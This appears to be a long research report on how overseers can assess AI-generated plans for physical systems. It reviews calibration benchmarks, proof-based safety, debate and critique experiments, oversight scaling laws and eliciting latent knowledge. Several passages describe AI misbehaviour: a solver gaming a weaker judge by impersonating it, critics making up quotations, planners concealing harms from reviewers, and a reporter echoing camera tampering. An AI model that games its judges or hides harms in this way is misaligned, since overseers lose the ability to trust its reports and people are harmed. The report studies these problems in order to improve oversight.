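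How well AI agents can foresee a result depends heavily on what they are predicting. In one set of battery liquids, all 13 agents predicted electrical conductivity very accurately, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. They scored only between −0.55 and 0.07 when predicting which of the same kinds of liquid would withstand the widest range of voltages. Anyone who trusted the agents on voltage because they had done well on conductivity would have been badly misled.

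More computation did not help. GPT-6 Astra typically ran 4.8 times as long at its maximum setting as at medium and scored no higher. In many poor runs, the agent carefully calculated something that did not determine the result. In one task, agents ranked eight compounds by how efficiently they fluoresce. The five runs in which agents ranked them by how the excited molecules lose energy without emitting light scored 0.55 to 0.88, while four in which they relied mainly on the strength of the light-emitting step scored −0.50 to 0.17.

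The agents also tended to make the same mistakes. On average, their rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). An overseer who polls several agents, or has two of them debate, may therefore get the same wrong answer from each.

Agents stated how well they expected to do in 63 of the 1,155 reports that Tu and colleagues analysed. They overestimated their scores by 0.20 on average, and their expectations correlated only weakly with the results (0.13). Sometimes they were underconfident, as when Claude Opus 5.5 reported low confidence on a strain-sensor task but scored 0.978, while most of the others got it wrong. A sample of 63 reports could miss a modest link between confidence and accuracy, and none of the 63 came from GPT-6 Astra. Newer models have made SciPredict's accuracy figures out of date, but there is no good evidence yet that these models are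 much better at judging when their own predictions are reliable.

### Training a model to give better probabilities

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration more directly with a benchmark called EDB-Bio. Each question states a biological hypothesis, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one cancer cell line. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the direct test supported the hypothesis.

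Igoe and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0, for perfect forecasts, to 1. The forecasting tournament used a version that runs from 0 to 2. Half of the hypotheses are true, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on Igoe and colleagues' scale.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 rated the true one as more likely about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time. But neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because the probabilities they stated were mostly too low. The benchmark's even split between true and false hypotheses may be partly responsible, since a model that expects most drugs to leave most genes unaffected could be right in ordinary laboratory work and still score worse here. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, the models' calibration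 improved modestly, but they got worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

The models also overreacted to evidence. A model that moves from 50% to 80% after reading one result has raised the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. This is justified only if hypotheses that get such a boost turn out true at four times the odds of those that don't. The actual differences were smaller than the models' updates implied.

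Training fixed much of this. Igoe and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3, an openly available model, to produce accurate probabilities. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked the true hypothesis higher 82% of the time, ahead of both leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so that comparison may have changed. The trained system was also better at choosing which experiment to run next, gaining about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best untrained model. That would help an overseer who can run only a few tests before a decision.

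Training data is hard to get for slow plans. Igoe and colleagues had 32,000 hypotheses with known answers in each of three fields. When they trained a version of their model on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept only 26% to 70% of the fully trained model's performance. Its probabilities were still on about the right scale, but it lacked the knowledge needed to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Nobody has thousands of insect releases with known long-term results to train on. A system trained on quick experiments might therefore give suitably cautious probabilities about releasing a wasp but be unable to identify which wasps are dangerous.

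### Proving that a plan is safe in a model

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a different approach called guaranteed safe AI. Each plan would come with a mathematical proof, so an overseer would not have to trust the forecasts of the system that made the plan.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. For a city's water, it would connect the chemicals added at the plant, the pH, the minerals inside the pipes and the lead at the tap.
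- The safety specification defines what the plan must not cause. It might limit the probability that the plan raises lead above 15 parts per billion in any district, compared with doing nothing.
- The verifier is a program that checks a proof that the plan meets the specification if the world model is right.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its current director, Nora Ammann, explains in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI systems would find a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is much easier to check than to find.

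One kind of certificate is a barrier function. Suppose a controller has to keep the pH of a city's water from falling below 7.5, and it adds lime whenever the pH drops to 7.7. Define

*B* = 7.7 − pH.

If the water starts at pH 8, *B* is negative. In every unsafe state, *B* is above 0.2. Whenever *B* reaches zero, the lime lowers it again. Since pH changes gradually, *B* would have to pass through zero before the water became unsafe, so the water stays safe. The verifier only has to confirm those three facts about *B*, without simulating every possible day.

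Proof is the strongest answer to Yudkowsky's claim that people cannot check plans they could not have made. An overseer would not need to follow the planner's reasoning, or even know whether the planner was honest. A proof also covers every case in the model, not only the cases somebody tested. Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that this makes a proof checker's feedback much harder for an AI system to game.

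Such proofs have already protected some machines. Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence programme in which software proven in this way withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Vaccine delivery timetables also look like a good candidate for such proofs.

### When the model leaves something out

Software suits this method because people wrote the rules it follows, which isn't true of an ecosystem. The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that biology and ecology have no models good enough to prove much about. A model of a wasp release would need data about native insects, and hardly anyone collects that data. Ammann acknowledges part of the problem, writing that fields such as epidemiology and ecology have "uncertain causal structure" and that the aim there may have to change from proving a model correct to checking its consistency.

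A simple bound shows how much this matters. Let *δ* be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows, and *m* the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

probability of harm ≤ *δ* + *m*.

If the proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million but there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important, the overseer can only be sure that the risk is below about 5%. A stricter proof would barely lower that limit. People have to estimate *m*, the chance of an important omission, by judgement because the proof gives no information about it.

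The Washington plan might well have passed with a flawless proof, because a model built in 2000 would probably have left out lead dioxide.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a model need not be complete if its assumptions about what it leaves open are cautious. Ammann wants models to be able to represent uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. The Washington model could then have treated the form of the lead as unknown and required the plan to be safe for every form on a list. This would have helped only if somebody had put lead dioxide on the list. The proof would then have failed, giving the engineers a reason to analyse a piece of pipe before the switch.

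Caution can also make a model less useful. A cautious model of the wasp release would allow for attacks on every native insect that nobody had ruled out. The proof would fail, and the ministry would refuse the plan, a decision it could have made without the mathematics. Feeding tests in quarantine could then rule out insects one species at a time, so the model would at least help the ministry identify which tests it still needed.

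Ammann's programme also includes monitoring after a plan has started, to check whether new observations still fit the model, and a backup controller that can take over. This would help with a power grid or a treatment plant, where operators can notice a deviation in time to reverse the plan, but it would not bring back the wasps.

### The British programme in 2026

Physical systems were initially central to Safeguarded AI. ARIA described the goal as a "gatekeeper" that would use scientific world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents, with the kind of guarantee people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme has since moved away from much of this original plan.

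In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems to use its tools, because general AI models were improving faster than expected. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the tools. It later abandoned a planned second round of funding for projects that combine software and physical systems, and gave priority to cybersecurity. Dalrymple, who had launched the programme, became its technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. The programme's total backing is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

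These decisions do not show that proofs about physical plans fail. Ammann attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the fading prospect of an international agreement to use gatekeepers. Dalrymple adds that feedback comes much faster in information technology. He currently favours a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. It would protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems from attack, but would not help a water company determine whether a new disinfectant is safe.

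Some physical work continues. The first-round projects are running to their planned end, and one team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann lists water treatment, vaccine supply and epidemiology among possible later uses, and has left open whether to fund another round of applications in 2027.

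## Do debate and critique help judges who cannot test the answer?

Until someone can prove that a plan for a river or a city is safe, an overseer has to rely on arguments about it. Researchers test whether AI systems' arguments help by giving judges questions whose answers the researchers already know. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer without an opponent.

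Experiments up to 2024 gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates about a long text did not make judges more accurate in 2022. From 2023 on, debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in consultancies between people, many judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested both debate and consultancy. When no text was hidden from the judges, those who saw a debate did not consistently do better than those who answered the questions alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), think that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding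 evidence rather than from judges checking arguments better.

Physical plans can involve hidden texts too. If a utility withholds test results, an opponent with access to its records can quote them to the overseer. But no text describes what a plan will do over the next fifteen years, so experiments that hide nothing from the judge are the better guide to unknown harm.

### People as judges

Two recent experiments recorded what people believed before and after they heard the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. The participants judged claims about the disease after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, which could cite research sources. Carro and colleagues chose ten technologies that few people know well, including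 nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of organs. For each technology, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about some detail, and another copy argued for a false one.

| Experiment | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
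| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments and consultancy in neither, but the second experiment's debate result is weaker than it looks. Carro and colleagues split 507 participants across five experiments, and the percentages imply that this debate group had only 92 people. Of these, 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. They started below chance, and random guessing would produce 53 or more right answers about 9% of the time, so the debate clearly corrected some mistaken beliefs but may not have made anyone a good judge.

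The comparison also overstates debate's advantage, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, consultants with the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while those with the wrong answer persuaded 51% of the judges who had started out right. A real adviser who was usually right would do better than this baseline. Still, an overseer who hears only from a plan's proposer can't easily tell whether the proposer is right.

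One-sided advice also made judges' confidence misleading. On the Brier scale that Igoe and colleagues used, Rahman and colleagues' judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Judges in the consultancies would have scored better, at 0.25, by saying 50% every time. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure.

Judgements made with high confidence after a debate were still more likely to be correct. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements in which people were at least 85% confident, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, though only 28% of the judgements remained. Even 75% would be too low for a ministry that must be more than 80% sure before it approves a plan.

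Carro and colleagues also calculated what small groups would have decided by voting. When they weighted each person's vote by confidence, the share of correct group decisions rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve the results. An overseer with several reviewers should therefore probably collect their verdicts separately before they talk.

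### When the judge is a weaker AI system

People can't read thousands of debates about routine plans, so an overseer might hand much of the judging to a trusted AI system. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model answered each problem and argued for its answer. In the debate version, a copy of that model then acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which saw the whole problem, judged whether the answer was right. The consultancy version, which had no critic, was a fairer baseline than usual because the consultant defended an answer it had chosen itself.

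Simple accuracy would reward a judge who approves everything, so Elasky and colleagues scored wrong and right answers separately. The score for wrong answers is

2 × (wrong answers rejected) / (all wrong answers + all rejections).

The score for right answers is calculated the same way, and the final score, macro-F1, is the average of the two. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of 43%.

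Elasky and colleagues also examined how judges reached their correct verdicts. The table's last two columns give the share of these verdicts for which the judge did its own checking.

| Strong model / judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
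| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's remarks instead of checking them. In the three that gained, the critic was better than the judge, the judge checked the critic's claims, and the judge's final score came within 3 points of the critic's own. These differences plausibly explain the gains, but there were only five pairings. The three that gained were also the most capable, so greater general ability might explain the gains instead.

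The critic's first message produced nearly all of the gain. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges that had benefited gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not provide the same benefit as the critic, so the gain did not come just from running more AI systems. The critic mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right answers as before.

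An overseer could copy this cheaply by commissioning one independent critique and checking each claim in it. But Elasky and colleagues advise first testing whether the critic is better than the judge at the task, which requires cases with known answers. A health ministry could collect enough of these cases within a season for delivery timetables, but not for the effects of imported wasps on native insects.

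Results for other AI judges were uneven too. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models changed little, probably because they already knew the facts. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. Correct minorities gave in to the majority more often than mistaken ones did. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Their members also had different personas, so the variety of models may not be the cause.

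### Letting the advisers agree

Forcing AI consultants to disagree may cause some of debate's trouble with weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had two consultants look for the specific point where their answers diverged. Each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's, for up to five rounds. They tested this on 620 difficult exam questions on which the consultants had initially disagreed and exactly one was right.

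On average, weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, 57.0% when the consultants wrote their arguments without reading each other's, and 49.2% with debate. Choosing one of the two consultants at random would have given 50%, so the debates did not help the judges decide between them.

However, the collaborative method largely bypassed the judge, who adopted the consultants' agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases that Jiang and colleagues counted. Following the better consultant in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, but an overseer would need a track record to know which consultant was better. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest and warn that two consultants can agree on a falsehood.

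This weakness matters for plans because AI systems often share errors, as Tu and colleagues' agents did when they predicted laboratory results. The advantage of Jiang and colleagues' approach over debate also disappeared when they used stronger judges, who could apparently learn from the conflict.

### Training a model to persuade the judge

The AI systems in these experiments did not learn from the judges' verdicts, but a model trained to win a judge's approval can learn what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout training. In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge read a solution and its approval was the reward.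 In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results.

The baseline solver soon learned to cheat. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

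Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with a correlation that is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correlation fell steadily in the baseline but took much longer to fall with debate. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% with debate. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

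A gain of two points is small, but it may matter more that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, while the baseline's declined. A developer who knew the correct answers could stop training the baseline at its peak. Nobody training a planner on effects fifteen years away would know when accuracy had peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful there than in mathematics.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which leaves little room to explain a subtle fault in a dam. They also told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that instruction. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, critics made up quotations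 and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably produce debaters that exploit the judge.

### As the gap in ability grows

An overseer's position gets worse as the planner becomes more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast. They took models' general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and had the models play four games. In each game, an overseer tried to stop an opponent from succeeding. If *G* is the overseer's rating at the game and *H* the opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is

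1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then estimated how game ratings rise with general ability, and this relationship can favour either side.

They also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to hold, so a chain of three links that each hold 80% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time. With the best number of links, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of success across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

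- 51.7% in debate, where the overseer judges which side is right;
- 13.5% in Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer;
- 10.0% in finding a backdoor, or secret flaw, in a program;
- 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape its developers.

Comparing debate's high figure with those of the other games is misleading, because a judge who picks sides at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. Across that gap, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 50% to about 52%. The estimate for a bigger gap is even closer to 50%.

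More encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that on most sets of questions, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were not much better at fooling them. This suggests an overseer should spend money on the best trustworthy judge available. But the study used models from 2025 and earlier that were prompted to deceive, and the 400-point figures depend on lines fitted to a modest number of games.

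Debate may work best when the judge is moderately less able than the debaters, because a judge near their level has little to learn from them and one far below may be unable to follow. Carro and colleagues suggest this explanation for their AI judges but call it tentative, because they did not vary the gap in ability directly. Human judges did improve in their experiment, although they were presumably the furthest below the debaters. Extra rounds may also help a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal from the solver made up for much of what they had taken away from their weak judge.

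### What carries over to physical plans

All these experiments had answers that someone could look up, calculate or produce on the spot.

| Experiment | What the judge assessed | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | Published research |
| Carro and colleagues | Statements about new technologies | Public sources |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programs and puzzles | Tests and hidden solutions |
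| Jiang and colleagues | Exam questions in science and other fields | Answer keys |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematical solutions | Answer keys |
| Engels and colleagues | Factual and logical questions, programs and games | Answer keys, tests and the games' results |

The claims used by Rahman and colleagues and the technologies used by Carro and colleagues come closest to physical plans, but neither group asked judges what a plan would do. One topic was mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Judges had to decide whether experts had expressed concern about such organisms, which they could do without any idea of what releasing one would do. Another question was about how many quantum computers McKinsey had forecast for 2030, which was already on record. Rahman and colleagues excluded claims that depended heavily on when someone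 asked. None of the experiments tested judges on an effect that had not happened yet or that nobody had measured.

The choice of questions also excluded the most dangerous kind of case, in which everybody is wrong. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that one consultant had answered correctly, and in Carro and colleagues' debates one side always had the truth to defend. In Washington in 2000, two advisers who both accepted the chemistry behind the federal lead rule would have agreed that the switch was safe, so there would have been no disagreement to study. Accuracy on questions that somebody gets right is therefore weak evidence of how well judges would evaluate plans on which everybody may be wrong.

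Some findings probably do carry over, because they concern how judges behave, whatever the subject. People who hear only a persuasive proposer are likely to be overconfident about water pipes as well as vaccines. When a critic's objection can be checked, as a complaint about a missing test can, a judge who checks it should do better than one who merely repeats it. The size of the gains is much less likely to carry over. Elasky et al. and Kenton et al. both leave open whether their results hold when no program can grade the answer.

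### Use by AI companies

Companies could answer part of this question by using debate on real work and publishing the results. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that there is "no documented case" of frontier AI companies using such oversight protocols in production.

The published experiments are consistent with that. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini-class model with debate, but they present this as research on mathematics and do not report using it for a product. The nearest exception may be the paired critics that Li and colleagues mention in large-scale training on mathematical proofs, but this is critique rather than debate, and people can confirm faults in a proof. Companies may also use debate without disclosing it, so the lack of documents is only weak evidence about what they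 do.

AI systems already review other AI systems' work in simpler ways. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first copy produced. They also cite a description of automatic reviews of AI-written code at Anthropic. Neither account mentions a critic rewarded for finding faults, or a test of whether the reviewer is better than the person who relies on it.

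### A test on past plans

Past plans whose effects are now known would allow a more direct test. Researchers could collect the documents that approvers had when they decided on plans such as changes in water treatment, releases of insects to control pests, and dams. They would need to draw cases from official registers, because histories of disasters leave out the plans that worked.

1. Researchers remove everything written after the decision, and sort the harmful plans into those whose harm followed from facts already in print and those whose harm nobody could have worked out.
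2. They assign engineers and biologists from neighbouring specialties at random to judge each plan alone, with a consultant, with one critique or with a full debate. Every group gets the same amount of time.
3. Each judge states the probability that the plan caused serious harm within fifteen years, and names one test to run before approval.
4. Specialists who do not know which group a judge was in decide whether the proposed test would have exposed the harm.

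In the Washington case, a judge would earn credit at the fourth step for proposing to run the new water through old lead pipe, even if the judge had never heard of lead dioxide.

The main difficulty is that AI systems' training data describes how famous cases ended. Researchers could change names and places, ask each model to predict the outcome, and drop the cases it recognises. The sorting in the first step provides a further check, because debate should help with harms that published facts implied but not with harms that nobody could have worked out. If judges improve equally on both, the debaters probably remembered the outcome.

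The experiment would also have to be much larger than existing ones. Each group would need about 370 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 55% to 65%, which is four times as many as in Carro and colleagues' debate group. Different people's judgements of the same dam are not independent, so researchers would need many plans as well as many judges.

About half of the plans in the test should be harmful, so that there are enough harmful ones to learn from. Serious harm may be much rarer in practice, and a larger share of rejections would then be wrong. Suppose judges with a critic reject 70% of harmful plans and 20% of good ones. In the test, 78% of the plans they reject would be harmful. If only one real plan in 50 is harmful, that share would drop to about 7%. Rejecting these plans would still reduce the share of harmful plans among those approved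 from 2% to about 0.8%, but a fifth of the good plans would be lost. That loss would be worth accepting for releases of insects, which nobody can reverse, but not for delivery timetables.

Most of the people who wrote these old plans presumably believed in them. The experiment could show whether debate helps judges find honest mistakes, but not whether it helps them find harms that a planner deliberately hides.

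## Would a plan that hides harm be approved?

A harmful plan can get past reviewers even if the planner doesn't know about the harm. When a planner submits many versions of a plan, or when training rewards it for approval, the plans that get approved tend to be those whose faults reviewers miss. A planner may also know about a harm and deliberately leave it out. An overseer can weaken the selection effect by limiting how often a planner may try, but a planner that deliberately conceals a harm may need only one attempt.

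### Repeated submissions

Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes 10% of harmful plans, and a planner submits 20 variants of one harmful plan. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one variant passes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^20 ≈ 88%.

The result depends on the reviewer's decisions being independent. If all 20 variants share one flaw, and the reviewer either recognises that flaw every time or never does, the chance that at least one is approved stays at 10% however many variants the planner submits. Twenty dams with twenty different weak points come closer to independence, because a reviewer who catches one weak point may still miss the next. A planner that learns from refusals can raise the chance further. If the pass rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point after every refusal, the chance of at least one approval over 20 attempts is about 99%.

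A log of submissions changes what an approval means. Suppose one proposal in ten is harmful, the reviewer passes a sound plan 80% of the time, and verdicts are again independent.

| What the log shows | Chance that the approved plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| The first submission passed | 1.4% |
| The fourth passed, after three refusals | 56% |
| No log, but one of up to 20 variants passed | 8.9% |

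Without a log of earlier attempts, the review has barely reduced the initial 10% risk. If the overseer can see that a plan passed only on its fourth attempt, they have reason to be suspicious of it. But honest engineers also resubmit plans after fixing them, so the log needs to record what changed and whether the change removed the fault or only made it harder to see.

Counting attempts also lets an overseer set a stricter standard in advance. To keep the total chance of passing a harmful plan at 10% over 20 attempts, each review may pass at most 0.5% of harmful plans. This works whether or not the verdicts are independent, because the chance that at least one variant passes cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. Under the stricter standard, the overseer will also reject more plans that are sound.

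A planner can avoid a count of its submissions by searching before it submits anything. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that learns to predict how people will judge a result, then searches for actions whose predicted results people would like. It could discard thousands of candidates and submit one, and the log would record a plan that passed the first time. An overseer would need to know how many candidates the system had scored. If the selection happened during training, there may be no such number, because training gradually adjusts the planner towards whatever earns approval.

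### What training on approval rewards

In point 20 of his MIRI list, Yudkowsky argues that people who rate AI systems make systematic errors, so the best predictor of their ratings will predict those errors too. A system that seeks the highest ratings will produce cases that people misjudge. He makes a similar argument in point 27 about tools that detect bad intentions inside a model. Training against such a tool favours both better intentions and bad ones that the tool misses.

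In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the first of these ideas with human judges. They trained language models with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve. People then had a few minutes to judge answers about a long text or computer programs. They approved more answers from the models after this training, including more of the wrong ones, even though the answers were correct no more often. With a whole day, a judge might have caught many of those errors. Kenton and colleagues later saw the same pattern with an AI judge, when their mathematics solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

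People can also like AI systems that serve them badly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which flattering models endorsed users' behaviour more often than other people did, and users trusted those models more. It also cites an analysis of real conversations with Claude, in which users favourably rated conversations where their beliefs or actions drifted from reality.

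A planner trained on approval could learn to prefer plans with early benefits and late harms, because it is rewarded before the harms occur. It could do this without learning to write anything false.

### Approval without attention

Fatigue also changes a reviewer's pass rate. Mitchell and her co-authors describe how people supervising AI agents approve one request after another until they stop looking closely, which some developers call approval fatigue. In research they cite, experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called the underlying problem an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails.

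Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiments. Much of their evidence concerns software or writing, and some is self-reported. They also describe a plausible way inattention could get worse. If developers count every approval as a success, approvals by tired reviewers become training data, and the next model learns to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

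An average pass rate can hide this problem. Suppose an alert reviewer passes 5% of harmful plans, a tired one passes 30%, and reviewers are tired a fifth of the time. The average is 10%, but a harmful plan that reaches a tired reviewer is three times as likely to pass.

Employers can measure a reviewer's attention by planting known faults among the plans and counting how many the reviewer catches. The reviewer would have to catch 29 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of such faults. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant, and having reviewers record their own opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation. Planted faults measure little besides attention, because whoever plants a fault must already know about it, and a reviewer could catch them all without knowing what lead dioxide is.

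Inattention matters most for routine approvals, since an overseer can spend months studying a rare decision such as a change of disinfectant. But a routine approval can remove a safeguard that a bigger decision depends on, as happened when EPA reduced lead sampling in Washington, D.C., before the city's water disinfectant was changed.

### The vault and the camera

A planner may know about a harm that even an attentive reviewer cannot see. The reviewer could ask the planner about hidden harms, but it is hard to train an AI system to answer truthfully. Christiano and his co-authors at the Alignment Research Center explained why in 2021. They called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge", where latent knowledge is what a system knows but does not report.

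"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system controls machinery too complicated for its owners to follow, and they watch the room through a camera.

1. A predictor takes the current camera view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. People judge whether the predicted video looks good.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve.

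Some actions protect the diamond, while others swap it for a fake or alter the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predictor can forecast the false picture only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering, and the owners want it to output that information.

People could add a reporter, a part of the system that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it on simple cases where they know the answer, and hope its answers stay truthful in complicated ones.

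Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's internal information into terms people understand. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so scoring those answers can't distinguish them. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them. It will also report that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering is good enough to fool a person.

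In the Washington case, the official lead figure corresponds to the camera. Suppose a planner could predict that the figure would be low because the samples would miss the worst homes. A direct translator would report that the figure was misleading, but a human simulator would report that lead was low, because anyone reading the figure would believe that.

Eliciting latent knowledge can reveal a plan's hidden harm only if the predictor has learned about it. A predictor trained on counts of crop pests has to represent whatever affects those counts, but it may contain nothing about native insects that nobody surveys. In that case, even the best possible reporter could not warn about harm to them.

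### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues took a series of training methods and looked for a case where each would fail. The table lists the main proposals, and the last two come from a public contest.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A person tampers in ways that other people would miss, then labels the result truthfully | The reporter imitates an ideal observer who checks for every trick a person could invent, and misses tricks that rely on physics nobody knows |
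| AI assistants teach the people who label the cases, for example through debate | Training may give the predictor some knowledge far more cheaply than anyone can explain it to people |
| People adopt the most accurate model of the world that a computer can find | That model may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond |
| Training penalizes complicated reporters, because human reasoning is complicated to copy | Translating a large enough predictor may be more complicated still |
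| Training penalizes slow reporters | On the training cases, working out what a person would believe may be quick |
| Training penalizes reporters that wait for the predicted video | It may be clear that the camera will fool people before it is clear whether the theft will happen |
| Training penalizes answers that conflict across similar cases | The reporter may learn to look consistent on every check that people can apply |
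| Training rewards answers that help a second AI system with some task | The reporter can use answers that nobody can check as a code |
| Answers must change gradually when the situation does | The predictor's internal description may jump even when the world barely changes |

The last proposal is for training to penalize answers that change suddenly when the world has barely changed. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The theft barely changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, so a direct translator gives almost the same answer, while a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". To penalize that switch, training would need to measure how much the world has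 changed, and the predictor's internal numbers may be a poor guide to that.

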